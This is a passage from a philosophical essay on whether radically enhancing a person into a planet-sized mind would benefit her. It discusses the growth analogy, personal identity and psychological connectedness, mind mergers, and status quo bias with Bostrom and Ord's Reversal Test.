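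Problems could also build up with successive changes. A brain that tolerates one change may not tolerate a fifth, because the first four have already taken it outside the conditions it evolved for. Some kinds of madness might take years to appear, and people's goals might shift too slowly for them to notice. Even small risks add up. With a 1 per cent chance of disaster at each step, someone who took 600 steps would have about one chance in 400 of avoiding disaster. Yudkowsky mentions two possible remedies: restoring people from backup copies, and having a very capable and trustworthy AI plan the changes so that each came with adjustments to everything that depended on it. He still thinks the goal is good.

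Bostrom and Ord are more hopeful. They point out that large brains used to be hard to feed and made childbirth dangerous, and that plentiful food and caesarean sections have largely removed those limits. These changes make somewhat larger brains more feasible, but they don't keep the parts of those brains in proportion.

Yudkowsky worries about the attempt rather than the result, but his worry still weakens the analogy. We are relaxed about growing up largely because it reliably goes well. If one child in three came out of adolescence permanently psychotic, parents would dread puberty, however happy the other two were.

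### Guides and companions

Nicholas Agar, who objects only to radical enhancement, has given the fullest reply to the growth analogy. Blackford explains that by "radical" Agar means far beyond such benchmarks as Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who died at 122. In *Truly Human Enhancement*, Agar (2013) argues that radical enhancement would be more psychologically disruptive than growing up. Children acquire their abilities slowly, through practice, whereas an adult might gain a new ability almost at once if a device replaced the part of the brain that does mathematics.

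Children also have adults to look after them while they change. As the philosopher John Danaher reconstructs the argument in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (2014), part of a parent's job is to stop a child from committing too early to something her adult self will reject. Agar's own examples are eight-year-olds who want to marry or join the army, perhaps for persuasive reasons. Parents can judge such things because they know roughly what adults care about. We have no posthuman parents, so we can't tell which of our commitments a posthuman would regret.

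Danaher thinks this objection is weak because the first person to make the change could guide the next, and the number of guides would grow from there. That seems right for a single change. But on the way to a planet-sized mind, someone would have to go first at every new stage, without a guide.

A child's friends also change at about the same rate as she does, and they all enter a world that adults have arranged to suit adults. Davies (2017), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, discusses how Agar thinks enhancement might affect a couple. If only one of them is enhanced, she may find the things they enjoyed together too simple and come to relate to her partner as an adult relates to a child. If both are enhanced, their interests may diverge. Davies sees little reason to expect this divergence, since a couple who met through a love of music would probably still love music, even if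 they had lost interest in Bach. He also thinks that unequal couples could still share sport, sex, food and travel. But he accepts that the risk is real, since the gap would be much wider than any that couples have faced before.

Parents and children could face a similar gap. Agar mentions John Wyndham's novel *The Midwich Cuckoos*, in which human parents cannot relate to children with far superior minds. Ordinary children catch up with their parents, and most can eventually talk to them as equals, but posthuman children would keep getting further ahead of theirs.

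### What adults have to lose

Children love their toys and friends but have seldom built a life around them, whereas many adults have marriages, vocations and children of their own. Agar (2014) gives the examples of love for a spouse and a lifelong passion for Jane Austen in a published reply to Danaher, *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*. He writes that we care about Austen because of what she tells us about human beings, and he thinks transhumanists consistently underrate the loss of such attachments.

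Bostrom considers commitments of this kind by imagining a Mr Bloggs, who is devoted to his wife. One of her strongest wishes is that he not become posthuman. Bostrom accepts that the change might then be bad for Mr Bloggs, but thinks the case is unusual, because with greater abilities most of us could finish our projects more reliably and often keep our commitments to other people too.

This is more convincing about promises than about love, because people can keep a promise after they have stopped caring about it. In Bostrom's own story, the enhanced person stops spending weekends in the pub talking about football with old friends, and finds new friends for conversations that now seem more important. Bostrom counts this among the early steps that improve your life "by any reasonable criteria". The old friends may disagree, and you might have disagreed too a year earlier.

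Danaher asks why the change couldn't be gradual, with each stage keeping strong links to the one before. Agar answers that we should want to prevent dementia even if it comes on slowly. But dementia is bad because it destroys abilities, so the example doesn't show that a slow gain in ability would be bad. Davies gives a better example. A young couple, deeply in love, go into politics, and over the years their marriage turns into a convenient display for the voters. Neither regrets it, and both look back on their early love as naive. Davies argues that if they had foreseen this, they would have had strong reasons to avoid it.

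Ordinary maturity can be unwelcome for the same reason. Davies describes a young radical who is afraid of becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father. She would be content by then, and the change would be well within the normal human range, but she still has reason to resist it. So gaining an adult's abilities is good for a child, but the values she ends up with may not be. Agar finds something "a bit tragic" about growing up. Danaher quotes lines in which Lewis Carroll offers to give up everything the years have brought him to be a child again "for one bright summer's day".

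### Perpetual childhood

Agar's most distinctive argument is that a person who kept growing would never become an adult. He defines adulthood as the stage when someone has the mental and emotional resources to make "final and decisive plans" about her life, and childhood as the stage that prepares her for it. A child's plans are provisional because her adult self will be a better judge of them. Agar avoids defining either stage by a list of human traits, since that would favour our own species.

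If you expect to become posthuman, your present plans are provisional too, since you may one day look back on your marriage and career as you now look back on a childhood craze for dinosaurs. You are then in a second childhood, and the posthuman may be in a third if she also expects to be enhanced. If it was wise to take one step, it may be wise to take another, and so on without end, so that no stage of life is ever mature. Agar calls this "the tragedy of unending enhancement". According to Danaher, Agar gives the example of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who hopes to saturate the cosmos with intelligence, a project that could put off adulthood for a very long time. A planet-sized mind might be in the same position, because it could keep expanding to other planets.

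Danaher objects that Agar's argument comes close to being true only by definition. If adulthood is the stage at which plans become final, nobody who will improve further can count as an adult. He also doubts that one stage of a life should have authority over another. People who were posthuman from birth would have no second childhood. If the only alternative to enhancement were death, even a small chance of surviving enhancement might be worth taking.

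Agar agrees with some of this. He sees nothing inferior about people born into a posthuman society, and he accepts that it can be right to risk death to avoid a greater risk of it, as when someone jumps from a car heading for a cliff. He says authority comes from the capacity to make good decisions, which normal adults have even when they choose badly. Most children want to grow up, so it makes sense to judge their choices by what their adult selves will think. An adult who doesn't expect to become posthuman has no such reason to defer to an imaginary posthuman's opinion of her marriage.

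This answer undermines his own regress. If the capacity to make good decisions is what makes someone an adult, then a posthuman who has that capacity is an adult, even if she will change again. A woman of 30 who knows that she will see things differently at 60 is not a child. It would be bad to have to treat every attachment as something you will soon outgrow, but whether you would have to depends on how fast your values change. A person whose values were overturned every five years could hardly commit herself to a marriage, but if they were overturned every thousand years, she would have time for several long marriages before they changed.

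Davies makes a related point with an imaginary endless beach that gets slightly better the further you walk. People who keep going never sit down to enjoy it, but most of us would stop somewhere and admit that the spot was a bit arbitrary. Agar answers that the human pattern of life is better than one that stops at an arbitrary point, because we don't see adulthood as just another stage. Davies replies that we need some stable period, but it needn't be the one humans have now. People already settle down at very different ages, and some are happy to do it late. If he is right, we could enhance ourselves and still avoid perpetual childhood by stopping at some point.

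### A child, an ape and a yearly offer

Suppose a nine-year-old begs not to grow up, and a pill would keep her as she is. Agar, who calls it a "Peter Pan" pill, thinks taking it would be unwise. Most parents would refuse to give it to her, even if she would be happy as a child for the rest of her life. A transhumanist may say that adults who refuse to become posthuman are making the same mistake. But once people can run their own lives, we think a cleverer neighbour has no right to overrule their choice of husband or career, and presumably a posthuman would have no such right either. The adult should therefore make the decision, though refusing might still be unwise. We are confident that the child is wrong because so many people have lived as both children and adults, but nobody has yet lived as both a human and a posthuman.

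Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, ape-like relatives of early humans, debating whether to raise their intelligence to our level. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or poetry, and it seems obvious to us that they should say yes. But we are the kind of creature they would become, so we are hardly neutral. Also, no Australopithecus grew into a human, since evolution made the change over a vast number of generations.

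A closer parallel would be a single chimpanzee whose mind scientists raised to a human level. She might understand a great deal but be unable to live happily with either chimpanzees or people. The case for doing it would be much better if her whole troop changed with her. Agar holds that chimpanzees are not objectively inferior to us, and that his own values would make it unwise for him to become either a chimpanzee or a posthuman. But his definition of adulthood requires the ability to form far-reaching desires about the direction of one's life. Chimpanzees probably lack this ability, so in his sense they never become adults. Raising a chimpanzee to human intelligence would then be more like helping a child grow up than turning a human into a posthuman would be.

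Finally, imagine that every year someone offers an adult a brain one-tenth larger than the one she has. No single step is dramatic, but if she always accepts, her brain will have the mass of the Earth in about 600 years. Davies's political couple went wrong through small steps like these, so she would need to compare herself occasionally with the person who accepted the first offer, as well as with who she was a year ago. Suppose people a step ahead of her were thriving, and she could stop whenever she liked and keep her friends. Her situation would then be quite like a child's, and the growth analogy would give her some reason to take the next step, but not to sign up for all 600 in advance.

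Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, proposes spreading the steps over generations. Each generation would receive a moderate enhancement, partly before birth or in early childhood, when there are no settled values to disrupt and few memories that will last. Every generation could decide whether to continue, and if the only step available were a radical one, he thinks people should not take it. This would restore much of what makes growing up safe, because children would have parents only slightly behind them and friends at the same level. But each person would grow up only once, into an adult slightly more capable than their parents. The planet-sized minds would be our remote descendants, not anyone alive today, so the growth analogy could not show that their existence would be good for us.

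## Whether we would survive becoming such minds

Suppose one woman takes all the steps herself, instead of leaving most of them to later generations as Brennan proposes. The mind at the end may have a wonderful life, but she gains from it only if that mind is still her, or close enough to being her.

Bostrom illustrates the problem with Mr Bloggs, the devoted husband, and the composer Joseph Haydn. Suppose Haydn had the better life, even by Bloggs's own standards. A process that gradually turned Bloggs's body and mind into Haydn's still might not benefit Bloggs. He would lose all his memories, goals and skills, and his entire personality. If those things made him who he was, the process would end his life and give Haydn's to somebody else. Bostrom thinks becoming posthuman is different, because a person could keep much of what Bloggs would lose.

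### What she would have to keep

On bodily accounts of personal identity, you survive as long as your body, or enough of your brain, survives. A planet-sized computer that replaced your brain would therefore not be you. Psychological accounts, which most transhumanists favour, require only that your memories, intentions and character carry over in the right way. Other philosophers hold that identity is a further fact, beyond all the facts about body and mind, and perhaps depends on a soul.

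The philosopher Derek Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, distinguished psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or still having an old character trait. Continuity needs only an overlapping chain of such links. You may remember nothing of a certain day when you were six, but you remembered it the day after, and the chain continues from there to the present. Connectedness comes in degrees, and over long periods it can fade to nothing while the chain stays unbroken.

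Parfit concluded that these relations, rather than identity, are what matters in survival, and he suggested that connectedness is the more important of the two. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) compared people with nations. Once we know how England's people and institutions changed after the Norman Conquest, there is nothing more to find out about whether it was still the same nation.

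Bostrom does not commit himself to one account. He lists seven conditions under which the case for survival would be strongest:

- (a) the changes add or improve capacities without sacrificing old ones
- (b) they happen gradually, over a long time
- (c) the person freely and competently chooses each step
- (d) she can still exercise her old capacities from time to time
- (e) she keeps her old memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions
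- (f) she keeps many of her old relationships
- (g) the change fits her life story and her idea of herself

He thinks she might survive even if some of these conditions failed, and that we should not be stricter about technology than about migration or religious conversion. Some of the conditions seem to have little to do with survival. An army conscript does not choose his new life, but he is still the same man. Choice, relationships and life story matter more to narrative identity, the story through which someone understands who she is.

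A planet-sized mind would have plenty of room for old memories, and could set aside a small part of itself to play the piano at human speed. Keeping its old friends would be much harder, unless they had changed too.

### Lives of several centuries

Long life is the easiest case. Bostrom imagines a scientist disabling the ageing process in his cells overnight. The scientist might worry that the treatment would fail and he would die, but not that he would cease to exist if it worked. A prisoner with one day to live may gain 40 years from a pardon, over 14,000 times what he had expected, and he remains the same person.

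The bioethicist Walter Glannon (2002), in *Identity, Prudential Concern, and Extended Lives*, argued that much longer lives would be undesirable because they would severely weaken the links between past and future states of mind. He held that those links give us reason to care about our own future. Harris (2002), in *A Response to Walter Glannon*, summarised the worry as being that biological lives would outlast psychological ones. In Bostrom's account of the argument, the links could not span about 200 years.

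Bostrom replies that he can easily think of projects that would take him several hundred years. Old people often remember early adulthood well, and better memory would remove much of the difficulty. Glannon's argument would also imply that growing up is undesirable, since adults do not remember early childhood and small children make no plans for decades ahead. These are good answers to a limit of 200 years, but they help less over a million years, unless the person has some reason to keep her current memories and plans.

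People feel somewhat detached from such distant selves. In *The Mental Landscape of Imagining Life Beyond the Current Life Span*, Tausen, Csordas and Macrae (2020) asked 271 people to imagine a Monday morning at work, either at their present age or at 201 or 501, with no physical or mental decline. Participants rated how much the person they pictured felt like them, with 100 meaning very much. The averages were 82 for the present, 67 for age 201 and 70 for age 501, with no significant difference between the two older ages. Supporters of life extension kept their sense of connection when asked to imagine being 180. This suggests that the detachment comes largely from the strangeness of the idea. The results don't show how connected a real 501-year-old would be to her youth.

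In *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood*, Danaher explains why Agar doubts that storing memories is enough for us to survive. Remembering your own life means reconstructing it with the mental resources you have now. If those resources changed radically, your earlier life might no longer seem significant to you, and you might be unable to remember it as yours, even if the records were perfect.

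Philosophers disagree about whether one person could live so long that no direct psychological links remained between the earliest and latest parts of that life. According to *Is Connectedness Necessary to What Matters in Survival?* (2001), the standard psychological view is that one person would have lived the whole time, because continuity, an overlapping chain of such links, is enough. The philosopher David Lewis held that survival requires connectedness, the direct links themselves, so different people would occupy a sufficiently long-lived body at different times.

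### Whether the transhumanist case contradicts itself

Ralph Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, argues that transhumanists rely on two incompatible views of identity. His target is the radical kind of transhumanism, in which machinery replaces the whole nervous system or a computer runs a copy of the mind. A planet-sized mind would almost certainly be of this kind. He grants that the result would be conscious, and argues as follows:

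1. Transhumanists say we should want to become posthuman because we would escape death and live much better lives.
2. This appeals to a strong interest in our own future existence, which makes sense only if identity is a further fact.
3. They say that we could survive the change because a person is a pattern of memories, values and dispositions, which technology could preserve.
4. This makes sense only if identity is nothing more than such patterns.
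5. Identity cannot both be a further fact and be nothing more than a pattern, so the usual case for transhumanism is incoherent.

Weir's link between self-interest and a further fact comes from Parfit. Suppose a machine copies your mind onto a computer and destroys your brain. If identity is a pattern, you have survived. Now suppose it makes two copies. They can't both be you, since they are two different people, and neither has a better claim to be you than the other, so apparently you have not survived. But each copy has everything the single copy would have had. It would be absurd to fear the making of a second copy as you fear death, so identity can't be what you should care about.

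Lewis tried to avoid this result by saying that two people had shared your body all along, and that both survive the copying. But if someone then destroys one computer, one of those two people dies even though a mind continuous with hers lives on. As Lewis admitted, this is again continuity without identity.

Ernest Sosa's reply is more promising. He argues that someone who loves cubes and learns that cubes are just solids with six square faces should start valuing such solids. Likewise, if survival turns out to be just a pattern continuing without branching, we should value that. Weir replies that people once prized amethyst because they thought it prevented drunkenness, and that anyone who learns it is ordinary violet quartz may reasonably value it less.

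The amethyst example fits only if we value survival because we believe in something like a soul, but many people who have never believed in souls still want to be alive next year. Weir's argument also applies to ordinary plans. If the pattern view makes it unreasonable to care strongly about your own future, it undermines the case for saving for a pension as well as the case for becoming posthuman. A transhumanist can reply that whatever reason we have to care about next year also gives us some reason to care about a posthuman future, if enough of the links remain.

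Transhumanists could instead accept that identity is a further fact and argue that it would carry over. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a brain with silicon circuits, one per cent at a time. He argues that you would survive the first replacement, since ordinary cell death does similar damage, and that each later one is much the same. Weir responds that he could survive having one per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not having a brain made entirely of Lego. Silicon circuits, unlike Lego, would perform the functions of the old tissue, but this settles the matter only if we assume that identity depends on function. If identity is a further fact, no experiment could show when it had been lost. Weir remarks that transhumanists have only engineering to rely on, whereas religious believers can trust God to bring the soul through.

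They might also stop relying on personal survival. Weir quotes Bostrom as saying that preserving identity "is not everything" and that we might be satisfied if parts of ourselves flourished. Weir thinks this would have much less appeal. He would rather live on by having children and writing philosophy articles than by leaving digital replicas. He adds that anyone who values the links should prefer enhancements that change as little as possible. That would be right if the links were all that mattered, but a person might accept weaker links in return for a much better life.

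### How much would be left after 82 doublings

In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen propose measuring this exchange by multiplying the strengths of the links along a chain. If each stage keeps a fraction w of its links to the stage before, the fraction left after n stages is wⁿ. Small losses therefore compound over the 82 doublings from a human brain to one with the mass of the Earth.

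| Doublings | Mass of the brain | Links left if each doubling keeps 99% | Links left if each doubling keeps 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 tonnes | 90% | 35% |
| 41 | 3 billion tonnes | 66% | 1.3% |
| 82 | about that of the Earth | 44% | 0.02% |

Mass is only a proxy for change here, because nobody knows how much doubling it would alter someone's character, and a person might gain a lot of storage without changing at all. But the figures show how every step could be survivable even if almost no connection remained by the end. At 90 per cent, each new stage has good reason to think of the previous one as herself, but the original woman has little reason to think of the planet-sized mind as herself.

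The multiplication assumes that old links fade as readily as new ones. She could prevent that by protecting a core of memories and aims at every stage. Gustafsson and Kosonen's rule allows for this, because a strong direct link counts even where the chain is weak. They suspect that long-lived uploads would drop old memories to make room for more useful ones. A planet-sized mind would have little need to do so, because the contents of a human brain would take up a tiny share of its space. A greater danger, which Agar raises, is that the memories would survive but no longer matter to anyone.

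Gustafsson and Kosonen also multiply future well-being by the strength of the links to find its worth to the person now. If every doubling adds as much well-being to a year as her present years contain, which is a generous assumption, a year as the planet-sized mind is 83 times as good as one of hers. If each doubling keeps 99 per cent of the links, that year is worth about 36 of her present years to her. If each keeps 90 per cent, it is worth about five days, and it would have to be more than 5,600 times as good as a present year to be worth as much to her as one.

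Someone who thinks that continuity is enough will reject these discounts, because an unbroken chain would make the planet-sized mind's happiness entirely hers. But a slow enough change could also connect Bloggs to Haydn by an unbroken chain. Anyone who doubts that Bloggs would gain from gradually becoming Haydn must think that direct links matter too.

### A misfortune, or simply no benefit

Weak connection does not by itself make the outcome bad. Parfit imagined beings that reproduce by dividing and whose memories and aims gradually fade. He wrote that one of these beings would be as psychologically distant from a remote successor as Parfit himself was from his great-great-grandson. We don't usually mind that our great-great-grandchildren will be different people with their own concerns. We may hope that they do well, but we don't count their pleasures as ours.

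Unlike a great-great-grandson, though, the planet-sized mind would continue a life that the woman might have gone on living as herself. How much she loses depends on the alternative. If she would otherwise have died at 85, she loses nothing by having a remote successor, and she gains all the earlier stages, to which she is still closely linked. If she could have stopped after a few doublings and lived for another thousand years, she might lose some of those years by going further. But ordinary change would also weaken the links over a thousand years, so stopping would not keep her as she is.

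If the change is gradual, there need not be a moment when anyone dies, and each stage can have a good life and willingly take the next step, so it is hard to identify anyone who is harmed. The weak links between stages therefore count mainly against the claim that becoming a planet-sized mind would be good for us. They do not show that such a mind would have a bad life, or that the world would be worse for containing it.

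### Many people in one mind

A planet-sized mind might also form if many people merged. Combining the brains of all eight billion people alive would account for only about 33 of the 82 doublings, but merging would threaten identity long before everyone had merged.

Parfit considered two people who fuse while unconscious and wake up as one. The new person might remember both lives. If one loved Palladio and the other Giotto, the new person could love both. But if one voted Labour and the other Conservative, the new person would be a floating voter. Parfit denied that this clearly counts as death. He argued that many people welcome treatments that change some of their traits, and that partners could choose each other as carefully as people choose whom to marry, perhaps after a "trial fusion".

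This is reasonable for two well-matched people. In a merger of a million, every memory might survive, but each person's aims and character would have about as much influence as one vote in a city. Whether a person had survived would then depend on whether we judge survival by memory or by character. Hoel's fear that a group mind might amount to mass murder goes too far if all the memories remain and everyone joined willingly, but a member could still lose nearly everything that made her a distinct person.

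Weaker mergers are possible. The Oxford ethicist Hazem Zohny and colleagues describe a range from loosely connected pairs to fully merged minds, and list psychological domination and the loss of mental privacy among the dangers. *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, by Danaher and Petersen, argues that people are wrong to dismiss the idea as a nightmare, because a hivemind could be desirable and allow a form of flourishing. Even if that is right, the flourishing might belong to the hivemind and not to the people who joined it. A loose network that people could leave would be much safer for its members than a full merger.

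### Promises to other people

A person might be sure of surviving and still have reason to refuse, because other people depend on her or because she has made a promise. Mr Bloggs was in this position, because his wife wanted him to stay human. Going ahead might wrong his wife even if he gained enormously.

If the links are weak, it is unclear who has to keep the promise. Parfit thought it plausible that people can bind only their present selves, so a much later self might not be bound. He imagined a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Years later, he asks. She may feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, and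 that this older man has no right to release her from it.

Someone who planned to become a planet-sized mind could take similar precautions, such as putting money in an irrevocable trust for her children. But children also need a parent's attention, and she can't leave that to a successor who may not care about them. If she has stopped ageing, she could wait until they are grown. Marriage has no such end point, so she would have to change together with her husband, ask him to release her from her promise, or stay as she is.

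## Status quo bias and the Reversal Test

People who would rather stay human may give reasons such as a marriage, a promise or the fear of losing themselves, but transhumanists suspect that many of them object mainly because human life is what they are used to. Bostrom and Ord call this status quo bias, and define it as an "inappropriate (irrational) preference" for an option because it keeps things as they are. By this definition, a woman who keeps her old car because a new one would cost too much isn't biased, but she is if she overrates the car because she already owns it.

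### The evidence that people favour what they have

In one well-known experiment, one group of students received decorated mugs and another received large bars of Swiss chocolate. Anyone who wanted to swap could hold up a card. The experimenters had assigned the gifts at random, so about half the students should have received the one they liked less, but about 90 per cent kept what they had.

Bostrom and Ord are cautious about this result because the students may have grown fond of their mugs, which would make it sensible to keep them. Affection is a less likely explanation in other cases. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, asked people to imagine inheriting a large sum from a great-uncle and choosing whether to invest it in a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. In some versions, much of the money was already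 in one of these, and moving it would cost almost nothing. An investment was much more popular when the money was already there.

Raymond Hartman and colleagues surveyed electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including the one they already had. Of those with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it, and only 5.8 per cent chose the reliable service. Some of these choices may be sensible, since people who have lived with power cuts for years may already own a generator, but it would be surprising if reasons like that explained all of them.

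Status quo bias seems to come partly from loss aversion, a tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. Of those told that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it. Of those told that 400 would die under it, which is the same outcome, only 22 per cent did. Becoming posthuman would bring both gains and losses, so people who use human life as their baseline are likely to give the losses too much weight.

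Some of these findings have replicated better than others. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's scenarios in two experiments with just over 300 Americans each. They found the bias again when people divided a road-safety budget, invested the inheritance or chose between jobs at different colleges. It was strongest for the budget and modest for the inheritance. People chose each of the four investments most often when the money was already there, but the difference was not statistically significant for the two companies. The bias largely disappeared when people chose the colour of a car they had ordered, although the original study had found it there too.

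Xiao and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because changing the colour of a car costs nothing and has a predictable result, whereas a new job may mean moving house and working with strangers. If they are right, part of what looks like bias is reasonable caution about the burdens and uncertain results of change. Becoming a planet-sized mind would be much more like taking a new job than choosing a car's colour.

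Their replication did not include the mug exchange or the electricity survey. Related evidence comes from research on defaults, the options people get unless they choose something else. *Understanding the impact of status quo bias and the default effect* (Chambers, 2023) includes a review by Laurens van Gestel, who notes that several analyses found medium to strong effects for defaults, but that publication bias has badly affected research on "nudges" in general. So people probably do tend to stick with what they have, but the strength of this tendency varies a good deal from one decision to another.

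### Why the present value is unlikely to be the best

Even if people are often biased in this way, a particular objection to enhancement may be sound. Bostrom and Ord designed the Reversal Test to help tell sound objections from biased ones. Suppose someone thinks that raising a quantity, such as average intelligence, would make things worse overall. We then ask her whether lowering it would make things better. If she thinks that would be bad too, she has to explain why no change to the quantity could improve matters. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions applies the test to a speed limit of 60 miles an hour. Anyone who opposes both raising it to 70 and lowering it to 50 should be able to explain why 60 is better.

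The test rests on a rough mathematical argument. Let V(x) be how good things are overall when the quantity has the value x. The present value is a *local optimum* if V is lower at all nearby values on both sides, as at the top of a hill. A curve usually has only a few such points. Nearly everywhere else it slopes, so a small move in one direction or the other would be an improvement. It would therefore be a coincidence if the present value were a local optimum.

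If something set a parameter to its current value, it need not be a coincidence that this value is the best one. A cook who has salted a soup to taste will say that either more salt or less would spoil it. She is probably right, even if she has no theory of salt, and her tasting is enough to explain why.

Some opponents of enhancement pass the test because they would welcome a change in the other direction. The philosopher Michael Sandel argues against genetic enhancement because he believes parents should be open to children they did not design. He seems to think parents already have too much influence over what their children are like, and Bostrom and Ord accept that his view may pass.

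### Four ways to defend the present value

Natural selection gives us some reason to think that a human trait is already at its best level. The ratio of heart size to body size, for example, is probably about right, because people whose hearts were too large or too small for their bodies would have left fewer descendants. Bostrom and Ord argue that this defence fails for intelligence. Circumstances have changed since we evolved. A taste for sugar used to help people survive and now makes many of them ill, and abstract reasoning matters far more today than it did on the savanna. Evolution may also have missed some improvements because they needed several mutations at once. Above all, it selects for having descendants, which is different from having a good life, and it may well have favoured a capacity for cruelty. These are good reasons to doubt that our intelligence is at its best level for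 us, but they don't show that we could raise it safely, given Yudkowsky's warning that the parts of the brain evolved to work together.

Another defence of the status quo is that changing it would be disruptive. The United States might be right to keep its old units even though few people doubt that the metric system is better. If everyone became more intelligent, schools would need new curricula, some games would become too easy, and ordinary parents might struggle with much cleverer children. Bostrom and Ord reply that this disruption would happen once, while the benefits would be permanent. They accept the defence in the case of height, because making everyone four inches taller would have no obvious benefit, and our clothes, cars and buildings would no longer fit us. A planet-sized mind should bring greater benefits than extra height, but building one would use up a planet.

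Someone might also argue that it is prudent to leave things alone when the possible gains are small and the possible losses enormous. Bostrom and Ord reply that the results could also be much better than anyone expects, so uncertainty counts against a change only if the expected losses outweigh the expected gains. They add that greater intelligence might protect us from other dangers, such as pandemics. This is a fair reply when we could stop or undo the change. When the change is permanent, the case for waiting is stronger, because we can learn something in the meantime and still go ahead later, although everyone who dies before then misses the chance to benefit.

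The last defence is the person-affecting view, which counts only benefits to people who exist already or will exist anyway. It gives no general reason to create new beings just because they would have splendid lives. But existing people would still have reasons to improve themselves. Almost everyone agrees that it would be foolish to eat lead paint and become slightly less intelligent. So either it would be good to become slightly more intelligent, or our present level happens to be ideal. Existing people might also benefit from having cleverer children, who could cure more diseases and take better care of them in old age. These reasons support modest enhancements, but not a change so great that the person who benefits would be someone else.

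### The poisoned water supply

Bostrom and Ord have a second version, the Double Reversal Test, which they think deals with all four defences at once. They explain it with a story:

1. A poison gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. It will cause everyone mild brain damage.
2. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Surely we should use it.
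3. Many years later, the poison begins to disappear. If we do nothing, people will recover from the damage and become more intelligent than they were before the disaster.
4. It would be absurd to pour in fresh poison to prevent this.
5. But the outcome will be the same as if a healthy population had used the therapy. So it would be good for a healthy population to use it too.

The story separates two meanings of "status quo": the present level of intelligence, which the therapy preserves, and whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. Someone who defends the present level in step 2 and non-intervention in step 4 has switched meanings, which suggests she was never attached to the level on principle. Bostrom and Ord add that we already take account of objections about evolution, costs, risks and the interests of existing people when we judge step 4, since we should want the poison back if those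 objections were strong enough.

However, our intuitions about this story may depend too much on the poison, because deliberately damaging people's brains is horrible whatever the best level of intelligence may be. Suppose the therapy were instead a pill that people had to take every year. When the water cleared, they could keep taking it and become more intelligent than ever, or stop and return to where they began. Many people would want to continue, but stopping would hardly be absurd. Bostrom and Ord similarly conclude that if we had taken growth hormone to prevent a decline in height and the cause of the decline went away, we might have reason to stop. They mean to compare only consequences, and they admit that the two scenarios may differ in other ways, such as whether we do something or allow it. But it is difficult to keep such differences from influencing our intuitions.

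The philosopher Christian Weidemann raised a different problem in a 2009 essay on the burden of proof in applied ethics. He thought the double test could be useful but could also confuse matters, because the practical question about an enhancement may be whether its benefits outweigh the burdens of the transition. The disaster in the story settles part of that question in advance, because people have to pay for the therapy and give it to everyone just to stay as they are. By the time the poison disappears, gaining the extra intelligence takes almost no further money or effort. A healthy population would have to decide whether the gain justified the whole transition.

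### Longer lives and greater intellects

*Beyond Therapy*, a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, came close to applying the Reversal Test to lifespan. The Council suggested that a life might be worth less if its end were too far away to think about. It wondered whether we had already extended life too far, and so should perhaps undo some of the last century's gains. It then said it would not favour this even if it were possible, but did not consider the present lifespan ideal either. It dropped the subject after noting that average life expectancy in the United States had risen by 30 years in a century while the maximum had hardly changed.

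Bostrom and Ord think the Council's argument is incomplete. They say anyone who thinks it would be bad to double the present maximum lifespan should also say whether it would be better to halve it, and if not, why something near the present maximum is best. Their double test imagines that pollution begins to shorten everyone's healthy life, and a drug that slows ageing restores the lost years. If the air later cleared, people could expect to live longer than anyone had before. Hardly anybody would think they should take up heavy smoking to prevent that increase.

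A common reply, used as the example in LessWrong's entry on the test, is that longer lives would lead to overpopulation. If crowding were all that mattered, shorter lives would be an improvement. A critic may say that shorter lives would also deprive people of years they wanted. This explains why some length might be best, but gives no reason to think the present length is. People could also reduce crowding in other ways, such as having fewer children.

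The Reversal Test has much less force against someone who objects to living for ever, because it applies to quantities that vary continuously, and a life either ends or does not. A person may believe that life needs an end without caring much whether the end comes at 80 or 800. That is a coherent objection to immortality, but not to most of the extra years that transhumanists hope for.

The test easily refutes some objections to raising intelligence. Søren Holm and Kean Birch, two writers on bioethics, doubted that people would gain much if everyone became more intelligent, since nobody would gain an advantage over anyone else. If advantage were all that mattered, it would also do no harm if everyone became slightly less intelligent, for example from lead in the drinking water.

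The fear that cleverer people would invent worse weapons is harder to dismiss. A slightly less clever species might never have built nuclear bombs, and someone could consistently wish we had been that species. She would pass the Reversal Test, but she would also have to accept losing a good deal of medicine and science.

Another worry is that enhancement would increase inequality if only the rich could afford it. Bostrom and Ord ask whether society would improve if the rich suffered slight brain damage. If not, an opponent has to explain why the present intelligence of the rich is best for society. Bostrom and Ord also ask whether it would have been better for nobody to learn to read when only elites had access to education. But they admit that the test has a limit here. If someone's welfare is exactly average, raising or lowering it makes society less equal, so their present level is already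 the best one for equality.

### What the test can tell us about planets

A few extra IQ points or decades of life are small changes compared with growing a human brain to the mass of the Earth. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that the test generally gives a less definite verdict when the proposed change is very large, because a wider range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum. We may be fairly sure that a small increase would be an improvement and still have no idea whether a very large one would be.

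We can use invented numbers to illustrate how much difference this makes. Suppose a mind's life improves with each doubling of its size up to some best size, then gets worse at the same rate. Suppose also that the best size is equally likely to be anywhere within the next 100 doublings.

| Proposed change | Chance of going past the best size | Chance of ending up worse off than now |
|---|---|---|
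| 1 doubling | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10 doublings | 10% | 5% |
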